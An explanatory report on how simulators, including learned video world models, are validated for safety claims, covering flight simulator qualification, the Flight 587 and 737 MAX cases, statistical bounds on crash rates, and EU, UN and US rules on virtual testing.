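Pilots have trained in simulators for decades, and the rules for this training are an example of a mature credibility check. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), American airlines could at first use simulators to supplement, but not completely replace, training in the aircraft. The agency allowed wider use from 1980, as simulators improved.

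To qualify a simulator, an operator runs a list of manoeuvres in it and compares the results with data from the real aircraft, mostly from flight tests. The FAA sets a tolerance for each measurement. These are some of them:

| Test | How far the simulator may differ from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Normal take-off, from brake release to a height of 61 metres | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 6 metres of height |
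| Engine failure on take-off | The same, plus 2° of roll, 2° of sideslip and 3° of heading |
| Emergency descent | 5 knots of airspeed, and 1.5 metres a second or 5% in the rate of descent |
| Rudder pedals, moved to their stops on the ground | 2.2 decanewtons (5 pounds) or 10% of the force, and 2° of rudder angle |

These flight simulator tests measure how the simulated aircraft responds to the pilot, whereas realism scores for generated driving video mostly don't measure how the simulation responds to the driver. The test tolerances are also set in advance, so an operator can't decide afterwards that an error was small enough.

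Flight simulators are easier to check than traffic simulators. The same control movements in the same air should produce nearly the same flight each time, so a single recording can serve as the reference. The outcome of a merge depends on what another driver does, so a developer has to compare how often each outcome occurs in simulation with how often it occurs across many recordings.

Even a long list of tests leaves gaps. Meeting the take-off tolerances gives little assurance that a simulator accurately reproduces a stall, in which the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft behaves quite differently. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* added standards for stall training in 2016 and also addresses the range in which a simulator's model is valid. An instructor therefore needs to know whether the simulator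 passed its tests and where that range ends.

### American Airlines Flight 587

A simulator can also mislead through the exercise programmed into it. On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 flew into the wake of another jet shortly after take-off in New York. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder fully to the right, then left, right, left and right again. The aircraft slipped sideways until the forces tore off its tail fin, and it crashed into a residential area. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concludes that the aircraft would have steadied itself if he had stopped these rudder movements at any point before the fin broke.

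The first officer had practised recovering from extreme rolls in the airline's simulator. In one exercise, the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10° one way and then past 90° the other. To make sure it reached a steep angle, the programmers disabled the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the aircraft banked 50° or 10 seconds passed. Pilots didn't know this. In the reports that the NTSB reviewed, wakes had usually rolled large airliners by 30° or less, and never by more than 60°.

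Six pilots later flew the exercise for the investigators, trying four set recovery methods that ranged from partial use of the control wheel with no rudder to full use of both. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° with every method. A pilot could easily conclude that large rudder movements do little at first, although in the real aircraft they had an immediate and powerful effect. Comma.ai's learned simulator had a similar flaw, in that the simulated car drifted less than commanded.

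According to the airline's manager of simulation engineering, the exercise stayed within valid simulator data and left the manufacturer's aerodynamic tables unchanged. Checking those tables would therefore have missed the problem. The simulator also had a separate error. At 240 knots, the real aircraft should limit pedal travel to 7.9°, but pilots in the simulator moved the pedals 10.3° to 18.9°. The investigators traced the difference to software that made the simulated rudder cables too stretchy.

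The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of the airline's training programme as contributing factors. It did not find that the simulator caused the crash, only that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to exaggerate the danger of wakes and to learn control strategies that would have surprising results in flight. The NTSB did not mention the error in pedal travel in any of its 18 findings.

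The simulator's contribution is hard to separate from other influences. The airline's classroom course also encouraged pilots to use the rudder, and two colleagues described earlier flights on which the first officer had overreacted to a wake. Still, the airline had received warnings. In 1997 its own managing director of flight operations technical wrote that the simulators didn't accurately reproduce the aircraft in extreme manoeuvres and would probably give pilots false confidence. The NTSB later suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for some of this training. Pilots would learn less about how a recovery feels, but they would also pick up fewer false impressions.

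### The Boeing 737 MAX simulators

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor signal indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots can switch off the electric motor that MCAS uses, but they then have to bring the nose back up by turning a cockpit wheel by hand.

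In May 2019, Boeing announced that it had corrected the MAX simulator software and said the changes would "improve the simulation of force loads on the manual trim wheel" (The Week, 2019). A month later, the company admitted that simulators for the previous generation of 737s had the same problem (IndustryWeek, *Boeing Updates Older 737 Simulators in Wake of Fatal Max Crashes*, 2019).

In the second crash, the first officer would have needed 42 to 53 pounds of force to move the wheel, according to a Boeing calculation in the Ethiopian investigators' interim report, cited in Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. Correcting the aircraft would have taken 40 turns. The crew couldn't do it, so they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

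Boeing's statements establish that the simulators misrepresented the wheel, but not that this contributed to either crash. The Ethiopian final report gives the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands in response to wrong sensor data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB disputed the report's account of why the sensor failed. France's accident investigators agreed about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance. Pilots who had felt the real force in training might have slowed down or used the wheel sooner, though this is speculation.

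Such an error could escape notice under the FAA's list of tests. Its ten static control tests include how fast the electric trim moves and whether the trim indicator is accurate, but none measures how hard it is to turn the wheel by hand. A developer testing a learned simulator faces the same danger, because the tests can omit a rarely used action that may be the only one left in an emergency.

### Runtime checks and shared errors

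Since no test list is complete, engineers also limit the harm that a wrong prediction can do. One common design pairs a complex planner with a simple checker that can block its plans and trigger a fallback, such as staying in the lane and slowing down. ISO 26262 allows a developer to split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One permitted split assigns level D to the checker and no safety level to the planner. This split suits a planner that relies on a world model, because the developer can concentrate the strictest evidence on the checker, which is a much smaller program.

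Suppose the van is doing 30 metres a second and the car wants to merge in front of it at 25. The van closes in at 5 metres a second. If its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by

5 × 1.5 + 5²/(2 × 3) = 11.7 metres

A checker can refuse any merge into a gap smaller than the required distance plus a margin, even if the world model predicts with certainty that the van will make room. The checker still assumes a reaction time for the van's driver. If he takes 3 seconds to react, the car needs 19.2 metres. But the reaction time is a single number that an engineer can see, question and change, unlike the world model's representation of a van driver.

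The car can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens next. If the model predicted that the van would brake and the van hasn't braked after 0.6 seconds, the car can abandon the merge. The car has travelled 15 metres by then, so this check helps only if it started the merge early enough to turn back.

Both checks can fail if they get their information from the same source as the planner. If the car's perception software places the van 30 metres back when it is actually 8, the planner proposes the merge and the checker approves it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one error makes both the planner and the checker fail. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous merge once in 1,000 merges, and the checker wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 of those. If the errors are independent, a dangerous merge goes ahead once in a million merges. If 5% of the dangerous proposals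 come from perception errors that the checker shares, the figure rises to about 51 in a million, and improving the checker's formula would hardly reduce it.

A separate sensor, such as radar with its own software, would remove many of these shared errors, but not all, since a concrete barrier can hide the van from both the camera and the radar. Using different suppliers or programming teams helps only with errors that come from the suppliers or teams. A developer has to list what the planner and checker share, including sensors, maps, power supply and training data, and work out what would happen if each one failed.

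MCAS had no such protection. The 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of its wings to the airflow, but a congressional investigation found that MCAS used only one, Courthouse News reported. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two disagreed, but it didn't work on most of the fleet, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. The software otherwise worked as its designers intended, so more testing of its logic with correct sensor data would have found nothing wrong.

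A drug pump's dose limit can fail to prevent an overdose when the pump and the planner use the same wrong input. Suppose a planner chooses vasopressor doses, and the pump refuses anything above 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), but a nurse enters 154 kilograms. The planner orders 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the pump accepts it. Because both used the wrong weight, the patient receives 0.44, which is above the limit.

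A fallback also has to work in the time available. Under federal guidelines, pilots were assumed to respond to an MCAS failure within 4 seconds, but Courthouse News reports that Boeing had simulator results in which diagnosing and responding took more than 10 seconds. A driverless car can brake much sooner than that, but it still needs enough road to stop. On a slip road that is about to end, the checker has to refuse the merge while the car still has that room.

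## How much real evidence a simulated safety claim needs

Developers can use simulated tests to find faults in a planner or to argue that it is safe. The simulator can be much less accurate when the goal is to find faults, because developers can check each failure it reports. Suppose a simulator reports 1,000 crashes, and 900 of them could never happen on a real road. The developers waste effort on 900 false alarms but still find 100 real faults. If a simulator reports no crashes, developers have no failures to check, and if that result is wrong, an unsafe car goes on the road.

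Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) searched for faults this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see as it moved, and edited the starting images to add hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Because the real robot confirmed them, these two findings would be useful even if most of the other faults the simulator predicted were false.

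False alarms do more harm when nobody checks them. A developer who changes the planner to prevent every simulated crash may end up with a car that brakes for hazards that don't exist. Still, needless braking is usually easier to notice and correct than a flaw that causes crashes the simulator never showed.

### The rule of three

If each run has a probability p of ending in a crash and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

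(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 merges without a crash, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 merges in a row without a crash would occur less than 5% of the time.

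The rule requires independent runs, and simulated runs often aren't independent. Suppose a million simulated merges start from the same 1,000 recorded scenes, and 1 in 1,000 real traffic situations leads to a crash. There is a 37% chance that none of the recorded scenes is dangerous, and rerunning them may then never reveal the problem. The rule also requires the planner to stay the same throughout. If the developers fix a fault after run 500,000, the count of crash-free runs for the new version starts at zero.

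### Pairing simulated and real runs

Suppose a planner completes a million independent simulated merges without a crash. Its simulated crash rate is then at most 3 in a million. To relate this figure to real driving, the developers perform 30,000 merges with a real car and repeat each one in the simulator under the same conditions. No merge ends in a crash, either on the road or in the simulator, so the outcomes always agree.

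Every real crash either also occurs in the simulator or is a missed crash, one that happens on the road while the simulated car gets through safely. Therefore

real crash rate ≤ simulated crash rate + rate of missed crashes

If simulated and real outcomes agree in all 30,000 pairs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the simulator misses crashes at a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000.

| Evidence | Rate that it limits | Upper limit, per million merges | Confidence |
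|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated merges | Simulated crashes | 3 | 95% |
| 30,000 paired merges | Missed crashes | 100 | 95% |
| Both together | Real crashes | 103 | At least 90% |
| The 30,000 real merges alone | Real crashes | 100 | 95% |

The confidence for the combined evidence is lower because each of its two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

The real merges alone give a slightly better limit than all the evidence together, so the million simulated merges added nothing to the safety claim. A billion simulated merges would reduce the 3 to 0.003 but leave the 100 unchanged. To bring the total down to 4 in a million, the developers would need 3 million pairs. But 3 million real merges without a crash would, on their own, limit the real rate to 1 in a million.

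The simulator may be much better than this limit suggests, but 30,000 pairs are too few to show it. A simulator that misses a crash once in 50,000 merges would have a 55% chance of agreeing with reality in all 30,000 pairs. The real crash rate could then be about 20 in a million, seven times the limit from the simulated record.

### Ways to need fewer real runs

Developers have reasonable replies to this arithmetic. Each one replaces some of the real runs with an assumption.

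One reply is to reuse validation from earlier software. A developer who has run 30,000 pairs with each of ten planner versions has 300,000 pairs. If every pair agrees, the limit on missed crashes falls to 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the newest version encounters the simulator's errors no more often than the earlier ones did. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

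Earlier versions may also have had real crashes, perhaps on a test track, that developers can try to reproduce in the simulator. If the simulator reproduces all of 29 such crashes, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 10% of crashes like them. A million simulated merges without a crash would then put the real crash rate at no more than about 3.3 in a million, a much tighter bound than 103.

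The calculated limit of 3.3 can be wrong because developers also use the simulator to decide what to fix. Suppose an old version crashes 100 times per million merges, and the simulator reproduces 90 of those crashes. The developers fix everything they can see in the simulator. The new version crashes 10 times per million merges, and the simulator misses all 10. The simulator hasn't changed, but the share of crashes it misses has risen from 10% to 100%, so the limit is too low by a factor of three.

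Developers can also validate parts of the system separately. They can test brakes on a track and compare simulated camera images with recordings, which is cheaper and safer than testing whole merges in traffic. Suppose a crash requires two failures: the planner overlooks the van, and the van's driver doesn't brake. If each failure occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 merges and the two are independent, both occur together in at most 1 in a million. Establishing each 1-in-1,000 limit takes 3,000 tests without a failure, so the developer needs 6,000 tests instead of the 3 million it would take to test the combined rate directly.

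This assumes that nothing makes both failures likely together. Low sun could dazzle both the car's camera and the van's driver, much as one perception error can mislead both a planner and its checker. Separate validation also requires a simulator with separate parts. The survey describes OmniDreams, a driving system that generates only the sensor data and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. A video model that generates the road, the other drivers and the car's motion together can't be separated into parts for validation.

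The third reply is to concentrate on rare, dangerous scenarios. *Importance sampling* tests such scenarios more often than they really occur. To correct for this, it weights each result by the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose the van's driver is distracted in 1 real merge in 1,000, but in half of the simulated merges. Each simulated crash with a distracted driver then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 crashes. Ten such crashes in 100,000 runs imply a real rate of 2 per 10 million merges. Without importance sampling, the developer would need about 50 million runs to see ten of them.

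The developer has to know how often each scenario really occurs. If drivers are distracted in 1 merge in 100, the true rate is ten times higher. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have used importance sampling to test self-driving software. They add that the real mix of situations is hard to model and that an inaccurate mix can bias the resulting guarantees.

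Importance sampling also does little to show that ordinary scenarios are safe. Suppose a real car completes 30,000 staged merges with distracted drivers and has no crashes. That limits crashes of this kind to 1 in 10 million merges overall. But if the car has also completed only 30,000 ordinary merges, these could still end in a crash 1 time in 10,000, so the limit on the total crash rate is still about 1 in 10,000. The developer has to argue on other grounds that ordinary merges are safe. Such an argument may be convincing for hazards that engineers understand, but it doesn't cover hazards nobody has thought of.

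### Combining real and simulated results

Simulation can reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate an average, such as the average gap a car leaves when it merges. Suppose the gap averages 10 metres in 100 real merges, 11 metres in simulations of those same merges, and 12 metres in 10,000 further simulated merges. The difference between the first two averages suggests that the simulator overstates the gap by 1 metre, so the developer subtracts 1 from 12 and estimates a real average of 11 metres.

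This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because the same bias appears in the pairs and cancels out. The 100 real merges must be a random sample of the same kind of merges as the 10,000. If the developer ran real tests only in light traffic, the correction could be wrong for heavy traffic.

*Control variates*, an older method, lets the developer choose how much weight to give the simulator:

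estimate = real average + β × (average of the extra simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs)

With β at 1, this gives 10 + (12 − 11) = 11 metres, as before. With β at 0.5, it gives 10.5. The estimate is unbiased for any β that the developer fixes in advance, but some values leave less random error than others. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs, k extra simulated runs and the best β, the variance of the estimate is

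(1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × the variance from n real runs alone

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. If k is much larger than n, the factor is 1 − ρ², and the number of real runs needed for the same precision is multiplied by that factor.

| Correlation | Real runs needed, compared with real tests alone |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
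| 0.1 | 99% |

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, applied the method to real driving. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions and added 781 other simulated drives. The shortest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between the real drives and their reconstructions. The combined estimate of the average shortest distance was as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives, almost six times as many as they used. On curvy roads, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 70% for the same measure and by 74% for how well the car kept to the centre of its lane.

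These correlations are probably higher than a developer would get when testing a new planner, because the real and simulated drives used the same driving policy. The car in the reconstruction should therefore follow nearly the same path past the same vehicles as the real car did. In a separate comparison, Luo and colleagues used open-loop tests, which take less computation, to predict closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator. The correlation was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. A correlation that low would reduce the number of closed-loop tests needed by less than a fifth.

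The method barely helped for a four-legged robot, where the correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was 0.07 over 200 pairs. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

Badithela and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used a hand-built physics simulator, not a learned one. For a policy trained on a single task, the correlation was 0.72, and using 60 paired objects plus 700 simulated ones saved about a quarter of the real tests. This saving is smaller than the table suggests, probably in part because their method fixes β at 1.

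They then tested a general-purpose policy, π0, with objects in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the method saved just over 20% of the real tests. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer saved any tests. The simulator correctly showed that the fourth position was harder, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three. A driving simulator could likewise have a high correlation over a mix of empty and crowded roads but fail to show which crowded merges are dangerous.

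Badithela and colleagues also warn that the usual confidence intervals for control variates can be too narrow when there are few real tests. They checked this by treating one simulator as the real world and another as its imperfect copy. As they added more simulated runs, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often. Their own intervals remain valid for small samples and were also narrower than the control-variate intervals at stricter confidence levels.

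None of this solves the problem of rare crashes. To estimate a rate of 1 crash in a million merges to within about 20%, a developer needs roughly 25 real crashes, and so 25 million real merges. A correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated crashes would reduce this to 4.75 million merges, but the developer would have to know that correlation. If real and simulated crashes are equally rare, the correlation is roughly the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces in the matching run, and nobody can measure this share from pairs that contain no crashes. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and may miss safety-critical problems, and they leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

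### Measured agreement with real robots

The most direct comparisons of learned simulators with reality come from robotics. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, ran robot policies inside a video model that generates what the robot's camera would see after each action. A model that can interpret images, GPT-4o, judged from the video whether the robot had completed its task. They compared the results with published success rates for real robots on 17 tasks, with 10 trials each. An online summary of *WorldGym* gives the figures:

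| Policy | Success with a real robot | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The average difference is 3.3 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce with 170 trials per policy. The correlation across individual tasks was 0.78. The video model also ranked the three policies correctly, but the real difference between RT-1-X and Octo is too small to tell which is better. The ranking therefore shows little more than that the model could identify OpenVLA as much better than the other two.

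Such figures depend on the judge as well as the simulator. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated the 17 tasks in five video models, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The judge received only the first, middle and last frames of each rollout, as in *WorldGym*'s published code. Those frames may be enough to tell whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but the judge could easily miss a robot arm hitting something on the way.

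Choromanski and colleagues made a larger comparison, with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of Google DeepMind's robot policy. In familiar scenes, they report that the simulator ranked the versions accurately and simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated. They then changed the scenes by adding toys, covering the table with coloured cloth or giving the robot a new object to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most, and for the best version, the correlation between simulated and real success across these conditions was 0.86. However, the simulator underestimated success rates and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. People also had to score the videos, and each rollout lasted only eight seconds.

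*GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models over more than 324,000 rollouts and found that their reliability as evaluators depended on their training data, their memory and how they represented actions. A developer therefore can't assume that evidence that one simulator is reliable applies to another, or even to a new version of the same one.

### Why a correct ranking isn't enough

A simulator can rank planners correctly and still be far wrong about how safe they are. Suppose three planners crash 1, 2 and 3 times per million merges in a simulator, but 100, 200 and 300 times on the road. The correlation between simulated and real crash rates is exactly 1, even though every real rate is 100 times higher. A developer could use this simulator to choose the safest of the three planners, but not to decide whether that planner is safe enough to release.

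*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of *WorldGym*, worsened the OpenVLA policy by adding random noise to its actions. It then compared the policy's success in the paper's video model with its success in LIBERO, a hand-built robot simulator used as the reference.

| Noise added | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
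| 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The video model ranked the three versions correctly but predicted a 50% failure rate for a policy that failed 91% of the time. The samples were small, and the video model's estimates had standard errors of about 15 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a 41-point gap.

The video model instead underestimated the success of the original policy without noise in all four groups of tasks, by 24 points on average. It had learned partly from that policy's rollouts. A developer who added 24 points to correct for this underestimate would have predicted 74% success for the policy that actually achieved 9%. The same problem would affect anyone who validates a simulator with one version of a planner and reuses the correction for a version that behaves differently.

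Recent studies report even higher correlations, but mostly for rankings. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a project that compares robot policies in pairs. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.986 for a subset of policies. The company says its study tests whether simulation preserves the order of policies, not whether it predicts their success rates.

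Checking these rankings also depends on robot policies failing often. Even OpenVLA failed in about 30% of its real trials, so 170 trials were enough to distinguish it from the other two policies. If one driving planner crashed once in a million merges and another twice, each would need about 12 million real merges before the difference between their observed crash rates reached even twice its standard error.

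## What regulators require of simulation today

European law limits how far simulated tests can replace real ones. To sell a driverless vehicle in the EU, a manufacturer needs *type approval*, a certificate that a public authority grants for a whole model of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows the approval tests to use simulation, test tracks and public roads, but the authority must run or watch a minimum set of physical tests. For a vehicle that uses motorways, these include joining one while other vehicles approach from behind at different speeds.

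A few dozen merges can't show that a crash happens less than once in a million merges, so most of the evidence for a low crash rate has to come from the manufacturer, and much of it from simulation. Part 4 of Annex III to the regulation sets out how the manufacturer must show that its simulation is credible.

### What Europe asks of a simulated test

Part 4 names five properties of a credible simulation:

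- *Capability*: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it.
- *Accuracy*: how well it reproduces the data it is compared with.
- *Correctness*: how sound its data and algorithms are.
- *Usability*: what training and experience its users need.
- *Fitness for purpose*: how well it suits the vehicle under test and the conditions that vehicle will drive in.

How closely the assessor examines a simulator depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much its results influence the driving system. The regulation bases this approach on the tool ratings in ISO 26262. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. A simulator that replaces road tests of merging would presumably need the full assessment.

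The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. If the simulator has random elements, such as whether a van brakes, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly, which lets engineers replay a simulated crash.

Records must cover the data used to calibrate the simulator (adjust it until it fits) and the data used to validate it. Part 4 doesn't expressly require the two sets of data to be different. If a manufacturer validated its simulator on the same drives it was fitted to, the simulator would look more accurate than it is, and an assessor would have to notice the overlap from the records.

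*Verification* means checking whether the software correctly carries out its designers' model. The manufacturer looks for coding errors, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and searches widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulation behave unrealistically. It must also do a *sensitivity analysis*, changing the inputs and parameters slightly to find out which ones affect the results most.

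Take the earlier merging example, in which a van was closing in at 5 metres a second and the car needed a gap of 11.7 metres. Raising each number in that calculation by 10% changes the answer by different amounts:

| Number raised by 10% | Gap needed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 13.3 m | +1.6 m |
| Reaction time | 12.4 m | +0.8 m |
| Braking | 11.3 m | −0.4 m |

The manufacturer should therefore take the most care with the closing speed. A learned simulator may have billions of parameters, few of which correspond to anything an engineer could name. An engineer would learn much less about it from the same exercise, unless they varied the scene instead of the parameters.

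*Validation* compares the simulation with real measurements, such as positions and speeds over time, how often a sensor detects an object, or when the car starts to brake. The manufacturer can validate the whole system or separate parts, such as the tyres, the cameras or the behaviour of other road users.

Unlike the FAA's rules for flight simulators, Part 4 contains no numerical tolerances. The manufacturer sets its own thresholds and must justify them for the purpose of the test. Some freedom is unavoidable, because no single tolerance would suit models of both brakes and pedestrians. But this approach depends on the authority being willing to reject thresholds that are too loose. The authority can run its own physical tests to check the simulator, though Part 4 doesn't require it to.

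### From uncertainty to a safety margin

The manufacturer must also work out how wrong the simulated results could be. Part 4 requires it to estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and to carry all three through the whole chain of simulation tools to the final result. The manufacturer can estimate the uncertainty in the model's structure by comparing different modelling approaches.

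If the closing speed in the merge could be off by half a metre a second and the driver's reaction time by half a second, the car could need a gap of anywhere from 7.9 to 16 metres. A manufacturer that treated 11.7 metres as safe would, in the worst case, be about a quarter short of the distance needed. Part 4 calls for safety margins that reflect the uncertainty, so the cautious course is to fail any simulated merge into a gap under 16 metres.

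Adding a margin works well for distances and speeds. It is harder to do for whether the van's driver will yield, because the driver either yields or doesn't. The manufacturer would have to apply the margin to the probability of yielding, for instance by assuming that drivers yield less often than the simulator predicts.

The regulation also separates uncertainty that better knowledge could reduce from uncertainty that it couldn't. For example, more recordings could reduce uncertainty about how often drivers yield, but they won't remove all uncertainty about whether a particular driver will yield.

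The assessment ends by defining an envelope, the range of uses for which the simulator counts as credible. This envelope is narrower than the range of conditions the simulator was trained on. A simulator may have learned from thousands of merges in the rain, but if the manufacturer validated it only in dry weather, the manufacturer has no basis for using it to approve a car for wet roads. Part 4 also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same way in scenarios outside them. Physics gives a manufacturer good grounds to claim this for braking on dry asphalt, but it is hard to see what would be enough to support the claim for a driver's response to a manoeuvre nobody has tried.

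After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authorities of serious crashes without delay and report on safety every year. The yearly report must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with what the assessment found before sale. If simulated drivers yielded too readily, the error should appear in this report at the latest.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left Part 4 unchanged in the version of the regulation in force since 24 March 2026. It altered other parts of Annex III and added rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Until now, the EU has admitted driverless vehicles through a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission wants to lift that cap first for valet parking, where speeds are low and a planner can nearly always stop.

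### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that negotiators developed them in parallel so that the technical requirements would match. There are two texts because countries belong to different agreements. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's type approvals. GTR 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, which also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States.

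Both texts put less weight on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's own argument. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the proposal's record on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, one of the group's co-chairs said that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, likewise describes the safety case as replacing a single measure of performance.

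Simulated merges can be part of that evidence, but the manufacturer must also show that the simulator meets strict credibility criteria, which UN News (2026) reports apply to all test environments, including virtual ones. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* notes that the draft applied the credibility requirement to track and road tests as well. This is sensible because track tests can also misrepresent traffic, for example by using a foam car that doesn't behave as a human driver would.

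GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late addition to the text of the global regulation put to the vote in June, a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Anyone reviewing a safety case could use that document to check the manufacturer's claims. If the manufacturer states that its simulator can't represent a vehicle coming the wrong way down a slip road, 10,000 simulated merges don't support any claim about how the automated vehicle would respond to one.

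Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect on the same day, around the end of January 2027. By contrast, countries that voted for Regulation 26 have to put it through their own lawmaking process, and it binds manufacturers only where a country has written it into national law.

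Much will depend on how authorities interpret the rules. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers what evidence manufacturers should supply, how to approach test environments and how to structure a safety case. It is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. Work on a second phase has begun. At an October meeting, the European Commission listed virtual-testing provisions that need further work. Japan raised the problem of *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to the driving decision. Japan noted in its paper that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of a crash.

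The requirement for a credible simulator applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars, even though a human driver using driver assistance remains responsible throughout. United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that a car meets the federal safety standards, and they don't need approval before selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Most of the standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that reviewed 81 of them to work out how they apply to new designs, particularly self-driving vehicles.

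No U.S. federal standard specifies how accurate a simulator must be before a developer relies on it. A company could replace most of its road tests with simulation and sell the car, provided it met the equipment standards and any state rules. It would still risk a recall or a lawsuit if relying on a bad simulator led to a crash. NHTSA would normally examine the simulator only after a problem arose, whereas a European authority can question it before the first car is sold.

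NHTSA may be slowly moving closer to the international approach. In January 2026, it asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, partly to decide how that regulation might relate to future American rules. It has also started to update its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed chapters include one on safety cases and one on advanced testing methods, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The guidance would describe what NHTSA considers good evidence but wouldn't require developers to produce it.

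NHTSA's main source of evidence on real performance is crash reporting. It has applied to renew its reporting requirements for three years but ask for fewer details, which it says would focus the reports on information critical to safety. This would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer's simulator had predicted the kinds of crash that occur, though the companies hold much more detailed data on their own vehicles.

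### Context of use and model risk

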